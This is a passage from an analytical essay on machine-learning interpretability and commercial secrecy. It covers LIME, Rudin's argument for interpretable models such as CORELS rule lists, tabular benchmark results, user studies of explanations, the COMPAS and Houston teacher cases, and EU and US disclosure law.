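The method does find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on its test cases. LIME showed that the program relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. On websites from other sources, its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and versions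 retrained without those words did better on those websites.

### Rudin's case against explanations

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither an explanation that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases nor the black box it explains.

This goes too far as a general rule, since people sensibly use plenty of sources that are right nine times out of ten. But that error rate is a serious problem for someone looking for a value conflict, because the conflict may be in the cases the explanation gets wrong. Suppose a screener rejects all 20 applicants with long career breaks, and an explanation that ignores career breaks predicts that they will pass. If the explanation is right about the other 230 applicants, it agrees with the screener 92 per cent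 of the time but misses the one thing Hallie would object to.

Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different features. Her example is a 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists modelled categories of COMPAS scores with a logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor. Race still made a difference after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

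An example with an ordinary linear regression shows how this could happen. Suppose a score gives one point for each earlier offence, up to three, and ignores race. Two people from one racial group have zero and two earlier offences, so they score 0 and 2. Two people from another group have two and six, so they score 2 and 3. A regression that assumes every offence adds the same amount fits these scores best with 0.4 points per offence and an extra 0.3 points for belonging to the second group. The two people with two offences have the same score, but the regression predicts 1.4 for the one in the first group and 1.7 for the one in the second.

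Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The distinction matters to a judge who objects to using race as an input, because the regression would mislead her. If she objects instead to one group scoring higher on average, she does not need the regression, since the averages of 1 and 2.5 already show the difference.

Explanations can also leave out too much. Many programs explain an image classifier's output with a heat map of the areas that affected it. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose heat map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". Similarly, if a program highlighted the dates on a résumé, Hallie could not tell whether the screener had read them as a career break or as long service.

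Some explanations instead describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Rudin objects that several such changes may be possible, and that the easiest one differs from person to person. This matters most to applicants, but it affects Hallie too. Under the simple points rule described earlier, the applicant with seven years' experience and a career break missed the cut-off by one point. He would have passed with one more year of experience or without the break. If the software reports only the extra year, its explanation is true but gives Hallie no reason to object.

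*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends explained black boxes by measuring how well their explanations predict outcomes. Its black box correctly ranked 91.7 per cent of pairs of cases with different outcomes, compared with 90.0 per cent for an interpretable model and 89.5 per cent for a predictor built only from the black box's explanations. The paper concludes that people can keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the interpretable one would have shown them. This is a good reply to the claim that explanations are useless, but the figures are averages, and wrong explanations for 20 applicants with career breaks might barely affect them.

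### A model short enough to read

Rudin's alternative is to make simplicity part of the training objective. The computer searches for the model that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

The size of a rule list is the number of rules in it. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A list of three rules that gets 34 per cent of cases wrong has a total of 0.37, and a list of ten rules that gets 30 per cent wrong has a total of 0.40, so the computer chooses the shorter list. If λ were 0.001, it would choose the longer one. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

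Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) uses mathematical proofs to rule out most of them without testing each one. On criminal records from Broward County in Florida, it took less than a minute to find this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
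3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin counts this as three rules, since the last line covers everyone left over. On the Broward County data, the list's rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. A short list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people enter each of 130 items wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

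An interpretable model can also be a points table. Criminologists have used these since at least 1928, when the Burgess model predicted parole violations partly by giving people points for being a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the table could see this and object. Newer algorithms set the points from data and keep them to small whole numbers so people can add them by hand.

### Reading the rules as a judge would

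A judge could apply the CORELS list in court in a few seconds, and she would see at once that it uses age and sex. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A judge committed to treating men and women alike would notice a value conflict. Rudin describes sex as an optional input, so the judge could ask for a version without it.

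She would also see that the list does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, so she would know that she must weigh it herself. COMPAS does not consider it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Other value judgements are easier to miss. The rules predict arrest, but a judge who wants to know whether someone will commit another crime may easily read "arrest" as "crime". Arrests also depend on where the police are active, as in the earlier example of two men with the same four offences. Although the word "arrest" appears in the rules, the judge has to know why it matters to notice the value judgement.

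The list also does not show its decision threshold. Rudin's objective gives a false prediction of arrest the same weight as a failure to predict one. A judge who thinks that needlessly detaining someone is four times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested would want a threshold of 80 per cent. The rules do not show whether 55 or 90 per cent of the people they select were arrested. A developer could easily print that percentage next to each rule.

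### Accuracy on tables, text and images

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. Rudin's claim mainly concerns data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. They gained much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the records. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did.

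More recent results on tables are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that now compares prediction methods on 51 datasets and gives each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a method rated 400 points above another should beat it ten times for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reported ratings for 99 methods in October 2026, including these:

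| Method | Interpretable? | Elo rating | Average amount by which the best method's error was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and combined | Yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| XGBoost, default settings | No | 1,209 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Yes | 988 | 34% |

LightGBM and XGBoost add up the results of many decision trees, and such methods were the standard when Rudin was writing. The explainable boosting machine beats XGBoost with default settings and should beat a carefully tuned LightGBM on about three datasets in ten. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network that learns from many tables in advance and then makes predictions for a new table from the examples in it. It should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98 per cent of datasets.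 According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a different model led the benchmark by November 2026, with a rating of about 1,998.

Rudin's claim was therefore closer to the truth in 2018 than it is now. But Elo ratings show how often a method wins, not by how much. On average, the best method's error was 21 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's (7.9 rather than 10, for example). Hallie might accept that loss of accuracy to be able to see what counts against an applicant. The gap also varies between problems. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models of this type do well on small tables but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features.

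Choosing an interpretable model takes work too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not show in advance which would do best. Hallie's vendor would therefore have to try several. The methods that aimed for very short models also took much longer to train.

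An explainable boosting machine is also harder to read than three rules. It belongs to a family called additive models, which calculate a separate amount for each feature, or sometimes for a pair of features, and add the amounts up:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Hallie would see a curve for each feature, including one showing how the score falls as a career break gets longer. But John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. If nearly everyone with a career break also has a recent job that started late, the model can assign the penalty to either feature. A flat curve for career breaks would then not prove that they don't affect the score.

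Text and images are different because a single word or pixel means little without the others. Rudin accepts that neural networks greatly improved image classification, but describes one that is partly interpretable. It compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so it might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network uses these comparisons to produce its answer, so they are not a separate explanation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but a learned measure of similarity still determines whether two heads count as alike.

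The strongest models for text are large language models, so Karlan's claim fits text much better than tables. Résumés are text, but a vendor could turn them into a table of skills, years of experience and qualifications, and apply an interpretable model to it. Hallie could check the table against any résumé she opened. But if a language model filled in the table, it might describe the same job as "management" for one applicant and "administration" for another, and the interpretable model's rules would not reveal this.

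Another compromise is to use an interpretable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) found that such hybrids can assign some people to the black box arbitrarily, and can send most members of one demographic group to it while the interpretable model handles most members of another. Hallie might read the interpretable model's rules and approve of them without realising that they rarely applied to applicants with foreign degrees.

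### Choosing between equally accurate models

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models, based on the Rashomon set. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best model has an error rate of e, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error rate of at most:

e + ε

where ε is a small allowance. If the best model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model that is wrong up to 21 per cent of the time belongs to the set. Limited data often cannot settle which of many different models is best. Rudin argues that when the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis and refers to work with Semenova and Parr for a more formal version.

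The argument depends on what counts as close to the best. Rudin measures closeness against boosted decision trees such as LightGBM, which interpretable models still come fairly close to. If the benchmark is Kumo-Tabular instead, ε has to be larger for the set to include an interpretable model.

A large Rashomon set would give users a choice. Suppose three screeners each judge 80 per cent of applicants correctly. One subtracts points for career breaks, another adds points for elite colleges, and the third uses only skills and experience. Hallie could choose the third without losing accuracy. Comparing the three would also help her notice a value conflict, because she would see that the penalty for career breaks was optional. If the vendor offered only the first, she might assume that good predictions required the penalty.

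The choice would also affect individual applicants. If two screeners are each wrong about 50 of the 250 applicants, with no overlap, they disagree about 100 people. A vendor that picks whichever model its software finds first decides the outcome for those 100 people without considering any values.

Rudin thinks experts could use this freedom to add constraints to a model without losing accuracy. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) looks instead at matching individual users to additive models of similar accuracy, based on which curves they find easiest to read. But the model a user finds easiest to read may not be the one that best fits their values. For example, the simplest curves might belong to the screener that rewards elite colleges. Every model in the set also predicts the same target variable, so none will satisfy Hallie if she objects to predicting two-year stays.

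### Whether people find faults with explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

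This is encouraging, but the students saw the same pictures twice, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. Snow is also easy to recognise once a program highlights it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a stricter test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend programs that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the programs relied on a planted cue unrelated to the dog. The researchers warned one group about such cues but not the other. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw a heat map, scores for named concepts such as stripes, or the training pictures that had most influenced the output. The table gives the median ratings.

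| What participants saw | Sound program, no warning | Faulty program, no warning | Sound program, warning | Faulty program, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty program. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores gave it a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective when people do not already know what to look for. The ratings support a slightly more hopeful conclusion, because heat maps and concept scores did make unwarned people less willing to recommend the faulty program than the sound one. Training pictures lowered the ratings of both programs equally, so they made people more suspicious but no better at telling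 the two apart.

In separate tests on X-rays, heat maps often highlighted a hospital's label even when the program was ignoring it, which could lead a user to reject a sound program. The maps also failed to show that a program relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But it scores the explanations themselves, and Hallie would still have to spot the relevant difference.

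Explanations also affect where people look. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), participants searched pictures of chocolate moulds for faults with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. When a highlight was in the wrong place, people tended to dismiss the system's verdict without searching the rest of the picture. Hallie might likewise check whether the reason on her screen is true and never look for others. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges a 2023 study in which explanations did not reduce people's over-reliance on a system and sometimes increased it.

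### Whether people find faults in interpretable models

Studies of interpretable models have also produced some surprising results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, but everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions.

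People who could see how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although most would have done better if they had.

The researchers then showed participants flats that the model badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see this calculation corrected the mistake less than people who could not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

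Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. Yet the researchers had designed the unusual flats by reading the model and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. An interpretable model may therefore help someone who studies it in advance more than someone who glances at it while making one decision after another. Hallie would probably learn more from studying the screener's rules for an hour before applications arrive than from seeing them beside each of 250 résumés.

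*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports at most a small benefit from showing people how a model works. Its 280 participants predicted demand for bicycles, and their average error was 108.8 with a transparent model and 115.9 with a black box, a small difference given how widely individuals varied. The difference was larger between participants who could adjust the model's predictions and those who could not. Average error was 100.0 for those who could adjust them freely and 128.3 for those who could not adjust them at all.

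People can also read too much into a clear model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) studies decision trees and another simple type of model, and warns that users draw conclusions about things the explanations don't specify. For example, the CORELS list uses prior offences, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A judge might still infer that the list affects racial groups equally because it never mentions race.

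All of these experiments tested whether people could find mistakes or misleading cues, not conflicts with their own values. Finding a conflict could be easier in one respect, because Hallie knows what she cares about and can look for it, like the participants who received a warning. She could ask the vendor to mark every rejected applicant whom the software would have accepted without the career break. With a points table, the software could work this out exactly by adding back the points it had subtracted for the break. With a network that reads whole résumés, someone would first have to decide what each résumé would look like without the break.

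## Commercial secrecy

Everything Hallie might ask for, from a list of rules to a mark beside each applicant who lost out over a career break, requires the vendor's agreement. In Karlan's story the vendor refuses because the screener's workings are a business secret. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, distinguishes this secrecy from the opacity of very large networks. Their opacity is an unintended result of billions of sums that are hard to follow, whereas somebody decided not to tell Hallie what the screener predicts. Ferreira regards such concealment as a political choice, like keeping a state secret. The vendor could end it by publishing a document or just answering her question.

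### What a vendor can withhold

A vendor can withhold any or all of the input features, weights, decision threshold and training data. If Hallie gets the list of features but not the weights, she may see "gaps in employment" and not know whether a gap lowers an applicant's score by 1 point or 30 on a 100-point scale. If the vendor won't describe the training data, she can't learn that the screener reproduces the hiring habits of three companies that all recruited at the same few colleges.

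A screener built on a language model usually also has a system prompt, a set of written instructions from the vendor that the model receives before the user's request and that the user does not normally see. It might include the sentence "Prefer candidates who can start within a month", which would count against anyone with a long notice period or a baby due. Hallie could understand that sentence without any mathematics and object to it in a few seconds, but the vendor has chosen not to show it to her.

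Commercial deals can also shape an output. Georgia would have needed to know about the law schools' payment to understand her search results. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) describes an online shop that steers customers towards products with higher mark-ups. The customers may like what they buy and never suspect that something else would have suited them better.

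Vendors sometimes say that nobody is to blame for a system's criteria because it learned them from data. Ferreira replies that people still chose the data, the goal and the job the system would do. A vendor can disclose those choices even if its screener is a network that its own engineers cannot interpret.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, the risk score that some US courts use, is an example of a simple model that is kept secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the owner published it. The owner would have to give up its trade secret, but no new technology would be needed.

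COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges who don't know this may treat two defendants with the same score alike, even if one is charged with brutal assault and the other with scuffling outside a bar. A judge who knows has to adjust for the charge herself, and Rudin points out that this is very hard to do with a black box. If she adds weight for a defendant's violent past when the score already reflects it, she counts it twice.

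The COMPAS questionnaire also includes a question about whether a parent ever went to jail. A judge may believe that nobody should spend longer in prison because of what their parents did. She can't tell from the question whether the answer affects the risk score, because officials also use the questionnaire to plan treatment and supervision.

Secrecy also makes clerical mistakes harder to deal with. The estimate that about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms contain a mistake assumes that staff make independent mistakes on 1 per cent of 130 items (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin chose that rate as an illustration, and it is not a measured one. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS (formerly Northpointe), said in 2018 that its risk assessment uses only six inputs. At the same error rate, the chance of a mistake that could affect the score would then be about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99^6). Outsiders cannot tell which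 figure is closer to the truth without seeing the formula.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described one such mistake in The New York Times in 2017. A New York parole board had turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a very good record, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it mattered because the weights were secret. Although a typing error is not itself a value conflict, a board member committed to treating like cases alike would object to a system that accidentally gives identical prisoners different scores, and she could not have told how often this happened.

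### Two court cases

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge scores calculated by a secret method.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers on his form, that the trial judge had seen no more of the method than he had, and that there were other grounds for the sentence. Equal ignorance may be fair between a defendant and a court, but it meant the judge using the score could not check it against their own values. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS took account of sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and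 had received few answers.

The court said that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with each score, including that the company keeps the weights secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too harshly. These warnings are likely to make a judge more suspicious of every score without helping her identify the ones she should reject.

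In the Houston teachers' case (2017), the employer had bought a secret algorithm, as Hallie's had. The city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher improves pupils' test results. The district could end a teacher's contract over low scores. SAS withheld the code from both the district and the teachers, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher would get. Even when someone found a mistake, the district was reluctant to correct it, because recalculating could change every other teacher's score.

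A federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The judge wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

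Neither case gave the user a right to see the formula. Both also rested on constitutional duties that bind governments, so they would do little to help people rejected by a private company like Hallie's.

### Who gains from secrecy

Rudin argues that secrecy persists because it is profitable. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for a three-rule list like the one from CORELS, which a judge could copy onto a card. The company also loses nothing when a mistake in a score lengthens someone's sentence, though the prisoner may suffer for years. Rudin compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

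Another of Rudin's examples is BreezoMeter, a secret model that supplied Google with air quality estimates. During the 2018 California wildfires, it rated the air as good when other measurements showed dangerous pollution. Outsiders could not find out why, but they could tell that something was wrong from the ash on their cars, whereas Hallie has no such sign that a shortlist is unfair.

Dowding and Taylor analyse the problem with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A car owner cannot watch everything a mechanic does, so the mechanic may do unnecessary repairs and charge for them. Likewise, a user delegates part of a decision to an algorithm and cannot fully check its work. Dowding and Taylor apply the comparison to any case in which an algorithm's choices depart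 from what its user wants, whether through the company's design or an unintended bias, though they do not think that algorithms are selfish.

They call harms to outsiders algorithmic externalities and harms to the user herself algorithmic internalities. If a police force relies on biased crime data, for instance, the harm to the people it targets is an externality. But one decision can do both kinds of harm. Hallie's shortlist denies a rejected applicant a chance at a job and leads Hallie to break her own commitment to fairness, and secrecy prevents her from discovering either harm.

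Dowding and Taylor also describe many algorithms as "double agents", because they serve the company that supplies them as well as the user. When the output disappoints a user, she may not know whether the company designed it that way or the model learned something nobody intended. She can judge whether she is better off than she was without the algorithm, but not whether she could do better still or how far the company is exploiting her.

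The need to delegate doesn't justify most commercial secrecy. Some ignorance is unavoidable when people delegate, since a car owner who watched her mechanic's every move would save little time. But Hallie's screener would save her just as much time if the vendor told her that it predicts two-year stays.

Dowding and Taylor think the best remedy is institutions that help people choose between algorithms, such as competition, product reviews, certification and safety standards. Passengers board planes without understanding engines because they trust the inspectors. This works well where everyone wants the same thing, as passengers all want to avoid a crash. But people disagree about fairness, so a certificate would help Hallie only if it stated which standard of fairness it was based on.

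### Rudin's proposed mandates

The stronger of two rules that Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling such a black box could then count as a kind of false advertising. A government or foundation could replace the developer's licence income with a lump sum and release the model to the public. Rudin accepts that the rule could discourage useful products if it applied too widely.

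The weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy the black box adds, and sellers would have to try the alternatives.

The stronger rule fits COMPAS well, since interpretable models match its accuracy, but it would do less about newer systems. On the *TabArena* benchmark, the best black boxes now usually beat interpretable models, though not always by much, so a vendor could often escape a ban by showing a small advantage. The weaker rule still works there, because Hallie could decide for herself whether the difference is worth it, but it would not oblige the vendor to reveal anything about the model it sells. She might learn that a readable screener makes two more mistakes per 100 applicants and still not know how hers treats career breaks.

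### Defences of secrecy

The main defence of commercial secrecy is that companies have less reason to spend money on a model if competitors can copy it at once. Rudin grants that BreezoMeter might never have built its product if it had been required to publish it. This argument is strongest for weights and data, which are expensive to produce, and much weaker for a target variable or decision threshold, which a company can choose at little expense. A vendor could also reveal its weights to customers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them.

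European law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. This definition appears to cover a secret formula whether it is valuable because rivals would copy it or because customers would leave if they knew what was in it, though only the first reason has much to do with rewarding investment.

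A second defence is privacy. A screener's training data may contain the employment records of thousands of people who never agreed to let Hallie read them. But she could answer most of her questions without the records, using a summary of where they came from, which years they cover and how many women they include, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

Companies also say that secrecy prevents gaming. People who know how a search engine or spam filter works can find ways round it, and applicants who knew that a screener rewarded the word "leadership" would add it to their résumés. Rudin replies that a system people can game is probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy, which benefits everyone. This is too optimistic, because even a good measure can depend on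 facts that people can fake, such as the dates of a job. Dowding and Taylor suggest that companies could keep a system secret from the public but open it to trusted auditors or regulators.

The risk of gaming may justify hiding the formula from applicants. Hallie isn't applying for the job, so she has no reason to trick the screener, and the risk justifies hiding the formula from her only if she is likely to pass it on.

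Ferreira offers a broader defence of relying on guidance one doesn't understand, though not of secrecy itself. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is just as safe as one who understands burns. Most patients follow medical advice in the same way, and this division of labour lets people achieve more than they could alone. Ferreira thinks we should judge such guidance by whether it achieves the ends we use it for. This assumes that the process succeeds and that its ends are justified, which is reasonable for the stove, since parent and child both want the child to avoid burns. But the screener may serve an end Hallie doesn't share, and the vendor's silence prevents her from finding out what that end is.

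### European law

The leading European ruling on explanations and trade secrets is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced it, cited trade secrecy and told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

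The court ruled that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different may be enough. The word "actually" bears on Rudin's 2018 complaint that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate.

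If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

This right belongs to the person the decision is about, so the ruling gave the phone company no right to learn anything about the score it used to decide. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the same court held in the SCHUFA case (2023) that a credit score can count as such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a screener's rejections of 235 applicants whose résumés nobody opens might well count too.

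The EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including hiring software. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In Hallie's case, her employer would owe the explanation. It could truthfully reply that software chose fifteen people from 250 and that Hallie then interviewed six, without mentioning career breaks.

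*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that explanations should go further and cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how those data led to the result. It also argues that organisations should provide them without being asked. If regulators adopt that view, Hallie could benefit indirectly. Her employer would need to understand the system to explain it, so it would have a reason to demand answers from the vendor before buying.

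Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose and limitations. This would help Hallie more than any right her applicants have, but it does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 (text on EUR-Lex) to postpone these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

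The amendment leaves it unclear whether a rejected applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the chapter containing Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### US rules and lawsuits on hiring software

American states have taken several approaches, and most of them do not inform the employer who uses the software.

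| Rule | What it requires | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring | Applicants and employees |
| California civil rights regulations, from October 2025 | Employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years | Regulators and courts, if someone complains |
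| California privacy regulations, with compliance due by January 2027 | Businesses must give notice and, on request, explain how a system reached its output, but may leave out trade secrets | Applicants and employees |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers must give the businesses using their systems a summary of the training data, known limitations and tests for discrimination, but may leave out trade secrets | The user |

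Colorado's original law came closest to what Hallie needs because it required vendors to give information to buyers. But its trade-secret exception would have let a vendor withhold the weights. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and went on debating changes to it. New York City's bias-audit law instead requires employers to publish test results.

Lawsuits may lead to more disclosure. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, after employers using its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating. In January 2026 two applicants sued another supplier, Eightfold, claiming that its scores are consumer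 reports under a 1970 credit reporting law. If they are right, applicants could see their scores and dispute mistakes.

Lawyers in such cases may get to examine the software, but courts often order them to keep what they find confidential. An employer still using the same product might learn nothing unless the evidence becomes public at trial.

### What AI companies disclose about their assistants

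If Hallie's screener runs on a commercial language model, both the vendor and the model's developer may be keeping secrets from her. Some developers now publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. Both set out priorities in ordinary language, so a user can compare them with her own.

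These documents describe the companies' aims, which a model may not meet. OpenAI has also said that the public version of its Model Spec may not include every detail, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some models that the company trains for specialised uses. Hallie could not learn from either document how a model weighs an elite degree against a career break, and the companies may not know either.

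AI developers have also become less open more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates them on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, which is where Hallie would have to look for the origins of many biases.

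Part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers raised the standard for several items and rated some companies for the first time. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, but the researchers had to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A high score would not settle Hallie's question, because a company can publish a lot about its data and computing power without describing how its model judges résumés.

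Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosing information to a restricted audience instead of the public. A regulator may use this information to stop a dangerous product, but it has no reason to check whether the product conflicts with Hallie's particular idea of fairness. She can't check this herself because she doesn't have the information.

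Advertising raises the problem of hidden sponsorship again. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised they would not influence the answers. Someone like Georgia, who wants a representative range of views, would have to trust that promise or find a way to test it.

Disclosing a system prompt can quickly reveal a value conflict. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Anyone who wanted balanced answers could see the conflict, and xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. After another unauthorised change that May, the company began to publish Grok's system prompts. Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its Claude apps.

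Those publications do not cover the instructions that other businesses write when they build products on the same models. OpenAI's Model Spec generally ranks these instructions above the user's, and both it and Anthropic's constitution allow the assistant to keep them confidential. Suppose Hallie asks her screener to disregard career breaks, but the vendor has secretly instructed it to count them. The vendor's instruction would normally take priority. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. A model that followed this rule would tell Hallie that it had not done as she asked, but she would still have to get the reason from the vendor.

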